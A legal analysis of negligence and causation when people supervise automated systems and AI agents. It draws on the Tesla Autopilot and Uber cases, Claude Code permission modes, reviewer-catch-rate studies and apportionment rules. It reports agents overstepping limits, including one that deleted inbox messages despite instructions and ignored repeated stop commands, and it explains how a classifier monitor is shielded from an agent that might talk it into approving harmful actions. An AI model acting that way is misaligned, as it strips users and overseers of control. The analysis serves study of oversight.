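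The claimant must still prove that the design was careless. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* uses an American formula under which people are careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Slowing an agent to less than half its speed could be expensive, but having it mark the 40 riskiest actions each hour would probably be cheap and give the monitor 90 seconds for each.

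Htin would treat an operator as negligent if it puts a person in charge of an AI system without designing the job around what people can do. The rule is sensible, at least where the operator relies on that person for safety. Htin also criticizes laws such as the AI Act for requiring someone to be present without making sure they can oversee anything. That is a little unfair, because Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and stop them.

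Some agents do so much that no monitor could catch most of their errors. If the best possible arrangement would have caught only 45% of them, the claimant can't show that a more careful monitor or better-designed monitoring would probably have caught the error that caused the harm. The better complaint is then that the agent's permissions were too broad, because a limit on what an agent can do works even if nobody notices the error.

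When the monitor and the designer both work for the firm, a client who sues it has little need to separate one's responsibility from the other's. As with the clerk's approval, the firm can't clear itself by showing that its own check was nearly useless.

### A pilot, an autopilot and a test car

American judges dealt with people who supervise automatic machines long before AI. On 18 July 1947, an army fighter plane collided with a small aircraft over Wauseon, Ohio, killing the small aircraft's pilot and passenger. The fighter was flying at 220 miles per hour under "robot control", an early autopilot. Its pilot testified that he had looked in every direction every 15 seconds and never saw the other plane. He did not know he had hit it until he was back at his base.

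In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), Judge Freed held the US government liable for a collision involving a plane under robot control. He reasoned that those in charge of the plane still had a duty to keep a "proper and constant lookout", and that doing so would have prevented the collision. At 220 miles per hour, a plane travels about nine tenths of a mile in 15 seconds, so the pilot could have missed a good deal between checks.

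*Brouse* firmly establishes the duty but offers little on causation, because Freed did not explain how he knew that a more careful pilot would have seen the smaller plane in time. A pilot can also look out of a cockpit more or less continuously, but nobody can carefully read 400 log entries an hour. The families sued only the government, so Freed didn't have to consider whether the autopilot's design had made the pilot less attentive.

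In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if necessary but was streaming a television talent show. Uber's software had also failed to classify Herzberg correctly.

Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and in 2019 prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

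The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. That makes the causal case against Vasquez fairly strong. But the board also criticised Uber for supervising its safety drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to grow complacent. Uber had recently reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Because of the settlement, no civil court decided how to divide responsibility between the driver and the company.

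### Benavides and the 23 strikeouts

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury divided responsibility for a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, with his Tesla's Autopilot on. Autopilot steered the car and controlled its speed, but McGee was supposed to watch the road. He had pressed the accelerator and was going about 62 miles per hour, above the system's limit of 45 on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

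Tesla argued, with good evidence, that McGee alone had caused the crash. He admitted that watching for stop signs was his job, not the car's. He would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed. Both sides agreed that he could have avoided the collision or reduced its force by doing what he was supposed to do.

In June 2025, Judge Beth Bloom nevertheless let the design claim go to a jury. In the three months he had owned the car, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, each of which made Autopilot unavailable for the rest of the drive. He often got round them by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again. Tesla recorded this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. On the day of the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning.

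Like the Supreme Court in *Staub*, the judge accepted that there could be more than one proximate cause. She also found enough evidence that Autopilot's design had made drivers, and McGee in particular, complacent. His inattention was therefore part of the danger the claimants alleged, so it could hardly relieve Tesla of liability as an unrelated event might.

Tesla's best argument was about factual causation. One of the claimants' own experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, as drivers of ordinary cars often are. The judge replied that the claimants did not have to rule this out with certainty. That is the right legal standard, but it leaves the case against the designer open to the same doubt as the case against the monitor, because nobody can observe what McGee would have done in a car without Autopilot.

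On 1 August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It set compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's family and $70 million for Angulo. McGee had already settled. Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July, Florida's attorney general asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). Business groups argued in a brief that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in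 the industry (summarised in U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The appeal was still pending at that point, so the verdict is weaker authority than its size suggests.

A 2026 crash in Texas may turn out differently. A Tesla left the street and killed Martha Avila inside her house. The NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator, which "overrode" the driver-assistance system, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. McGee had never pressed his by more than 20%, and his car kept steering itself. Someone who floors the accelerator is driving, so the main complaint is about what they did, not a failure to watch. But Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* (2026) points out that both cars headed straight for a large, visible obstacle, so the design of the Texas car may still matter.

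### Moral crumple zones

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks people in Vasquez's position often take blame that belongs elsewhere. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that human operators with limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This protects the system and the companies behind it.

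Elish's evidence comes from past accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators misread the situation, cut back the emergency cooling, and received much of the blame. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot switched off after ice blocked the plane's speed sensors. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argued that accounts of the pilots' mistakes gave too little weight to how automation had left them unprepared.

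These accidents show how blame can fall on the nearest person, but not how often it does, because Elish chose them as cautionary tales. The idea also fits criminal law and public opinion better than it fits negligence claims, because victims usually sue whoever can pay. In *Brouse*, the government paid, not the pilot. In *Benavides*, the jury assigned a third of the responsibility to the manufacturer.

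One reply is that supervisors accept the role and can sometimes prevent the harm. McGee accepted the role each time he switched on Autopilot, and he had 11 seconds to look up. Htin would answer that people get worse at spotting problems the longer they watch a system that rarely fails, an effect called vigilance decrement. In Htin's view, lawmakers who require people to do what they can't do reliably are in effect "mandating a breach of duty".

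Vigilance decrement is a good excuse for someone whose mind wanders during the fourth hour of a shift. Htin also uses it to explain why Vasquez was streaming a show, but that goes too far, because someone who puts on a show has chosen to do something other than watch the road. The reply also has a weakness, because accepting a job doesn't make it possible to do, and "can sometimes prevent the harm" is not enough for liability if "sometimes" means 30% of the time.

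Negligence law can avoid Htin's trap if judges ask what a reasonable monitor would have noticed in the same job, instead of requiring the "constant lookout" of *Brouse* in work where nobody can keep one.

### The British rule for self-driving cars

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals with this problem by fixing in advance when a person has to take over. A vehicle counts as self-driving under the Act only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. The Act therefore does not protect drivers of cars like McGee's, which need constant supervision.

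The person who could take control is the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, they do not commit an offence because of how it drives, for instance if it goes through a red light. If they need to take over, the car must issue a "transition demand" they can perceive and give them enough time to take control. They become responsible for the driving once they take control or that time runs out. The car must also be able to cope safely if they don't respond. The user-in-charge still has some duties throughout, such as staying fit to drive.

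This protection concerns criminal offences. For civil claims, a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that was driving itself, and the insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault. The government has aimed to bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

Interface suggests that AI agents could have similar handover points, where a prompt returns responsibility to a user who is able and required to step in. For example, an invoice agent might hold a suspicious payment, explain what looks wrong and give the manager an hour to respond. It is much fairer to blame a manager who failed to respond to that prompt than one who had only a general instruction to watch the log.

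An agent fooled by a forged email is unlikely to issue an alert, because it hasn't detected a problem. A self-driving car that fails to recognise an obstacle may also give no alert, but the injured person can still claim from the insurer. Nobody has to insure an AI agent that handles invoices. If a legislature copied the protection for the person watching without also requiring insurance, it would only leave victims with fewer people to sue.

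### The manager and the log

In the invoice case, the manager's duty is easy to establish because watching the log was part of the job, but it is harder to say whether watching it would have helped. If the agent sent all five payments within two seconds, the manager could only have seen them in the log after the money had gone. If it sent one payment an hour, a manager who noticed the first could have stopped the other four.

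Repeated payments also give a monitor several chances. Suppose the agent sends one payment an hour, each payment appears in the log after it has gone, and the manager would stop the agent on spotting any of them. If the manager has the same independent chance of spotting each one, careful watching would have prevented the payments with these probabilities:

| Payment | If the manager spots 30% of bad entries | If the manager spots 80% of bad entries |
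|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 80% |
| Third | 51% | 96% |
| Fourth | 66% | 99% |
| Fifth | 76% | More than 99% |

A court that treated each payment as a separate loss could therefore find that the manager's absence caused the last three payments, worth €28,800, even at a rate of 30%. At 80% the figure would be €38,400. The chances are unlikely to be independent, because a manager who believed the agent's note "details verified" the first time would probably believe it again. That lowers the figures, but five payments of €9,600 to one supplier are also easier to notice than one.

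Even a manager who noticed only after the fifth payment could have called the bank. The bank might not have got the money back, but English law is more generous to claimants here than it was in *Hotson*. Under *Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a claimant who lost a real chance of avoiding a financial loss can recover a share of that loss if the outcome depended on what a third party would have done. A client would have to prove that a careful manager would probably have noticed and called. If the bank then had a 40% chance of getting the money back, the client could recover about 40% of it from the firm.

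The manager would have a good defence if the firm had also given them a department to run, or had given them access to the log but no way to stop the agent. The client's complaint would then be about how the firm had arranged the work.

None of this helps the developer much. Its argument is even weaker when it relies on an unread log than when it relies on the clerk's careless approval. *Benavides* supports the same conclusion, because McGee was far more inattentive than most managers and Tesla was still held responsible for a third of the harm.

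The developer is in a stronger position if the manager knew what was happening. Suppose the manager called the real supplier after the first payment, learned of the fraud and left the agent running to avoid a backlog. That would resemble Rover's decision to keep using a chisel it knew was dangerous. If the firm had a valid claim against the developer, it could probably recover the first €9,600 but not the other €38,400.

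## How much do people decide in current human-in-the-loop designs?

In recent tests, people checking an AI agent's work caught on average between about 14% and 65% of its errors, depending on the task and what they could see. In actual use, coding agents increasingly act without asking anyone. A court therefore can't assume that an approval in an agent's log was a real decision, made with the information, time, competence, authority and independent source that such a decision requires.

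### Permission prompts and automatic modes

Human-in-the-loop designs are best documented for coding agents. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a manual mode in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can approve or refuse each one.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial agents show only the bare command on a single line, which can tell the user very little. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026).

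Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan rather than each command. A plan is easier to follow than a string of commands, but the user approves it before seeing how the agent will carry out each step.

Automatic modes hand most approvals to another AI model. Claude Code's version, called auto mode, works like this:

1. The user's own rules come first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
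2. The agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without asking.
3. A second model, the classifier, checks nearly everything else before it happens. By default it blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage and changes to live systems.
4. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

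The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could otherwise talk the classifier into a bad decision. The clerk in the invoice case had no such protection, because the clerk saw only the agent's note "details verified".

Auto mode also has to determine what the user has already agreed to. To lift a block on force-pushing, which overwrites a project's shared history, a user can't just write "you can force-push". They must also name the branch, and the permission normally covers one action. This is close to the legal idea of an informed choice, but the classifier applies it imperfectly. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, the classifier let 17% through. In most of these, it identified the danger but wrongly treated what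 the user had said as consent.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar option, Auto-review, which passes approvals to a separate reviewer agent, according to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*.

With these modes, people mainly choose which mode to use, so they are largely configuring the agent rather than approving its individual actions. A user who never changes the setting hasn't made even that choice, because the developer chose the default.

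### Purchases, messages and the stop button

Browser agents usually question the user only before actions with consequences. Magentic-UI, a research system from Microsoft, lets users edit the agent's plan, take over the browser at any point and approve actions that the agent can't reverse. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone buying museum tickets, who must approve the payment. If the agent has picked the wrong day, the approval step helps only if the user notices.

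Payment mandates leave a better record of what the buyer agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a shared standard for purchases by agents announced in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digital documents that the buyer signs cryptographically so that any later change is detectable. A buyer who is present signs for a particular basket at a particular price. A buyer who will be absent signs an instruction in advance, such as to buy two concert tickets for no more than €200 when they go on sale, and the agent may then buy anything that fits. The signature is strong evidence of what the buyer authorised, but it doesn't prove that the buyer read the terms or that the seller was honest.

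Most agents let a person interrupt them, but this doesn't always work. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Repeated stop commands did not halt it, according to *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026). An agent may not follow a stop command typed into a chat, just as it may not follow any other written instruction. In Claude Code, however, the software itself enforces permission rules, according to Anthropic.

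### What users do with the prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic earlier reported 93%, but the two figures may cover different users, so they are weak evidence of a trend. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents.

Many people avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with them switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files.

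Experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Newer users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this increase as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but some interruptions were not about preventing harm. In 17% of them, the user stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

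Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are uncertain because Claude itself classified the actions and could see each one only in isolation. A person could also count as being in the loop without making a real decision. Human involvement was more common on the simplest tasks (87%) than on the most complex (67%), where a person might have more to add but would also have far more steps to check.

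### What a 97% approval rate proves

Anthropic thinks a 97% approval rate suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex. It may be right, but the rate alone can't show this.

If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are bad, a perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who reads nothing and rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches about one bad request on average. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were bad and whether the reviewer rejected them.

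The 39% rejection rate for plans has the same weakness. Users may read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste.

If the invoice firm's clerk had approved 97% of all payments over a year, that would be weak evidence of carelessness, since most invoices are genuine. The four seconds the clerk spent on the batch of 60 are much better evidence. A firm that wants to know whether its checks work could also plant harmless fake invoices and count how many its clerks catch.

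A long run of approvals is poor evidence of what someone would agree to next time. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that permission systems should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. They would also separate what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended. A developer who argues that "the user always approved this kind of thing" has to address both points.

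### How many errors people catch

In the largest test, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This supports a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session.

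The 13.6% calls for caution because the testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing at stake, and because Anthropic was testing a product it wanted people to use. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval on may have been doing riskier work.

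In a second experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent, and the programmers could freely check its code. In two of the tasks, the code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, which the programmers knew covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

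In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmers did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but only 35 checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and programmers misread the evidence from five of those. For example, one billing program ignored refunds. Rerunning the sample input did not reveal this, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would have. Checking also took skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

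What the screen shows also affects how people judge an agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge answers that a browser agent had already produced. They correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap is only suggestive. In a follow-up, an improved display helped people find errors faster but not noticeably more often, and it made them more confident when they missed one.

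People did better in Yan's experiment, where 113 participants without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that those who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven. The set-up probably explains much of the difference from 13.6%. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third were bad. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many routine ones, which is much closer to a clerk checking a queue of invoices.

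All these rates describe typical reviewers. Negligence depends on what a reasonable reviewer would have done, so a court could still find that a careful person would have refused a command that 86% of testers approved. But the published figures make it harder for a developer to show, as *Grant* would require, that it had good reason to expect users to catch dangerous actions in a long series of prompts.

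### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without adequate checking. Researchers often distinguish it from complacency, in which people monitor a system less because it has been reliable. Both develop from good experiences with a system. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

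Their experiment suggests that this can happen after a single correct task. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task on which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but its direction fits decades of research on automation.

Because of automation bias, human approval adds less as an agent becomes more reliable, even though the agent may cause less harm overall.

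Checking less can be reasonable. If an agent almost never gets a low-value task wrong, a reasonable person would stop reading every detail because it wastes time. Several participants told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked important work and let trivial work through. But the habit of approving requests may carry over to the rare one that needs attention, especially when it looks the same on the screen as the routine ones.

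### What the EU and Singapore ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be enabled to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Article 26 requires businesses that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

The two articles cover most of what a real decision needs. They don't expressly require enough time for each decision or a source of facts other than the system, although "support" could be read to include both. An operator could therefore appoint a trained overseer with full authority, give them ten minutes to review 60 payments, and argue that it had complied.

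Under the Act as passed, these duties apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most such systems, and the proposal was still pending in April 2026. Anyone relying on either article needs to check which date applies to the events in question.

Most everyday agents fall outside these duties. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but an agent that processes invoices is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. The paper adds that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

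Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, is voluntary but fits agents more closely. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's tools and access before using it, and decide which actions need a person's approval, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones. It also warns about automation bias and advises organisations to check whether their human oversight works. That check matters most here because the experiments show that reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether it does.

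### Liability sponges

Critics call an overseer who mainly serves to absorb blame a "liability sponge", an idea close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that the usual lists and summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability". Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving final approval to the user isn't enough to establish meaningful human responsibility.

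One way to test the criticism is to ask how much more harm would occur if the organisation removed the person. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers had refused only six of those. As a backup to auto mode, the testers would have added very little protection, though they would have given the organisation someone to blame.

But the criticism doesn't apply to every overseer. The testers who refused the dangerous command had the same prompt as those who approved it, and advanced programmers caught more than half of the hidden defects. A skilled reviewer with a clear display and an important decision can prevent harm, and it is fair to hold them responsible for not trying. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

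### The case for deciding in advance

If people are bad at judging hundreds of separate actions, they might do better by setting the terms beforehand. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use the example of an agent that handles a research leader's email. Approving every reply would defeat the purpose of having the agent, while reviewing its general patterns later would be too coarse to protect what she cares about. They propose that she first set rules, values and conditions for escalation, let the agent work within them, and then inspect the results and revise the rules.

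On this view, she is morally responsible for what the agent does, even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Under negligence law, she would be liable only if she had set careless rules.

Yan's experiment is the best evidence against relying on users to control what an agent does. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who decided on each action separately. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually approved the action when asked. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through.

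This shows that people avoid committing themselves in advance, not that firm rules fail. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision until a permission prompt appears. The case for advance oversight is therefore stronger for an administrator with time to think, such as one who forbids payments to unapproved accounts, than for a user filling in a settings page. How a rule is set also affects whether it lasts. If a Claude Code user writes "don't push" in the chat, the classifier will block the agent from uploading its changes, but that protection can disappear if the software shortens a long conversation and drops the message, whereas a formal "deny" rule stays in force.

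### Scoring the designs

The table applies the five conditions to the point in each design where a person is asked to decide. The last column covers whether that decision is likely to prevent harm. The verdicts are judgments based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Design | Information | Time | Competence | Authority to refuse | Independent source | Chance to prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
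| Prompt for every action | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Good | Poor | Low |
| Automatic mode, when it asks | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Low to medium |
| Confirmation before a purchase or message | Mixed | Good | Good | Good | Mixed | Medium |
| Signed mandate for one basket | Good | Good | Good | Good | Mixed | Medium to high |
| Signed mandate in advance | Poor | Good | Mixed | Good | Poor | Depends on the limits |
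| Stop control | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Mixed | Poor | Low to medium |

When an agent asks a person to approve every action, the effect of an action is often unclear from the bare command, and all the information on the screen comes from the agent. A programmer may understand the command, but most other people won't. Each prompt waits for an answer, but dozens of them create pressure to hurry. The person can refuse with one click. The prompts are unlikely to prevent harm because people pay less attention as the number of prompts grows, although Yan's results suggest that a few clear prompts would work much better.

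In automatic mode, the user answers far fewer questions and so has more time for each. When the classifier blocks an action, the user also gets a warning that doesn't come from the agent, though the classifier can't verify outside facts such as who owns a bank account. The user still needs to understand the technical action. The software as a whole stopped most dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, but the user gets no chance to stop the ones the classifier wrongly allows.

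When an agent asks for confirmation before a purchase or message, most people can judge the shopping basket or email, and they can take their time or cancel. They may not see the assumptions behind it, such as a ticket price that the agent estimated because it couldn't find the real one. In the Microsoft research, the agent did this in six attempts at one task, and only three of the users noticed. A buyer can check the price independently on the seller's own page in the browser, but that page isn't independent evidence that the seller is genuine. Because the confirmation comes before any payment, the buyer can still prevent an obvious mistake.

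A **signed mandate for one basket** does better on information because the buyer signs for exact goods at an exact price, and the agent can't change them afterwards. The decision needs no special training, and the buyer can decline to sign. Independence is only mixed because the signature protects against an agent that buys something else, but not against a dishonest seller. A buyer can also sign without reading.

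A buyer who **signs a mandate in advance** has plenty of time and can refuse to delegate at all, but doesn't yet know what the agent will find and so can't check it against another source. Writing good conditions also takes foresight. How much the buyer decides depends on how exact the limits are. The list of approved accounts that the invoice firm's administrator could have set is an example of an exact limit.

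**Stop control.** A person watching live may see what the agent is doing but not why, and relies mostly on the agent's own account. They often have only seconds to react, and recognising trouble takes some skill. Their authority is only partial because the agent may keep going after being told to stop, as the inbox incident showed. A working stop control is most useful against harm that builds up over many steps, such as deleting thousands of emails. It would not have helped at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

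## How is responsibility divided when several people touched the outcome?

English and American law both allow several people to be legally responsible for the same loss, and a court can then divide the cost between them. In the invoice case, the developer's careless design, the administrator's weak limit and the clerk's four-second approval could all be legal causes of the €48,000 loss.

### Who pays the victim, and who pays in the end?

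When two wrongdoers cause a single loss that nobody can sensibly split, English law generally makes each liable to the victim for all of it, which lawyers call joint and several liability. The victim can collect the whole sum from either, but only once. Whoever pays can then claim a share from the other under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The court sets the share it thinks just and equitable, based mainly on how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed to the loss.

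Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* gives an example from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. An NHS Trust, which runs public hospitals, buys an AI diagnostic tool, and a defect in the tool harms a patient. The Trust can't avoid liability by blaming the developer, but it can seek a contribution from them afterwards. The Trust's duty to treat patients safely is "non-delegable", meaning it stays with the Trust whoever does the work. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Taskforce thinks an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it wasn't careless in allowing the use of AI. The patient therefore doesn't have to work out who configured the tool or who approved its diagnosis.

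Many American states make each defendant pay only its own share. The *Benavides* jury found Tesla 33% responsible, so Tesla owed only 33% of the compensation. On the same findings, an English court could have ordered Tesla to pay all of it and left Tesla to seek a contribution from the driver.

The difference matters most when one of the wrongdoers has disappeared. Suppose the fraudster is gone, and the client successfully sues the firm and the developer for the lost €48,000. The court holds the fraudster 60% responsible, the developer 25% and the firm 15%. In England, the client could collect the full €48,000 from the firm. If each defendant paid only its own share, the client would get €19,200 from the two companies and lose the other €28,800. Some states that divide liability by share still make a defendant who failed to guard against a particular crime pay the criminal's share too.

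### When the victim was also careless

Contributory negligence can shift part of the loss back to the claimant. The Taskforce gives the example of someone who uses AI to plan a driving route and follows it despite knowing that it leads through serious hazards another route would avoid. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, notes that people who use AI outside business are less likely to be found negligent.

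According to the Taskforce's statement, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, contributory negligence can "reduce but not extinguish liability". A careless claimant can still recover nothing, however, if their conduct was as unreasonable as in *McKew*, because it then breaks the chain of causation. A developer sued by the invoice firm would therefore first argue that the firm's conduct broke the chain, which would defeat the whole claim, and ask for a percentage reduction only if that argument failed.

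Many American states also have a cut-off, often denying any recovery to a claimant who is more than 50% responsible. Under that rule, a firm that was 50% responsible for a €48,000 loss would get €24,000 from the developer, while a firm that was 51% responsible would get nothing.

Recovery also depends on whose money the agent lost. The clerk's carelessness reduces what the firm can recover for its own money, but it doesn't reduce the claim of a client who knew nothing about the agent.

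### When no single mistake made the difference

The "but for" test can produce an absurd result when several people make the same mistake. Suppose the agent, the clerk and the manager each check a payment, and the bank releases it if any two of them approve. All three carelessly approve a payment to a fraudster. If any one of them had refused, the other two approvals would still have released the money, so each of the people behind the checks could say that their own mistake made no difference.

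English law can avoid this through the doctrine of material contribution to damage, under which it may be enough that a breach contributed more than trivially to the harm. The doctrine comes from industrial disease cases. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker fell ill after breathing silica dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because the dust from that source had contributed to the disease.

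The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why the doctrine couldn't apply to AI harms, but law firms describe its scope differently. Mishcon de Reya limit it to cases in which no single contribution was either necessary or sufficient for the harm, which fits the three checks. Mills & Reeve describe it as covering several wrongdoers who contributed to a harm that would have happened in any event. That could include a case where a bank needs one approval and gets two, each sufficient by itself. A firm with several overlapping checks should not assume that each careless checker can escape responsibility by pointing to the others.

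### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit in California is testing whether a company that supplies AI can be liable alongside the businesses that use it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and that all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

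The federal discrimination statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. Workday argued that the statutes did not cover it because it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main claims go ahead in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that Workday's customers had allegedly handed it a traditional part of an employer's job, deciding whom to reject.

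Lin distinguished Workday's product from ordinary office software. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. She also imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so they couldn't be liable for intentional discrimination, and apparently nobody would be unless the vendor could be held liable. However, she dismissed the claim that Workday itself had intended to discriminate, because Mobley had not alleged facts to support it.

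In June 2026 Lin went further under California law. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) reports that she rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers', so Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the screening. An earlier claim that Workday had aided its customers' discrimination had failed because Mobley had neither identified an employer that discriminated nor alleged that Workday knew of the discrimination.

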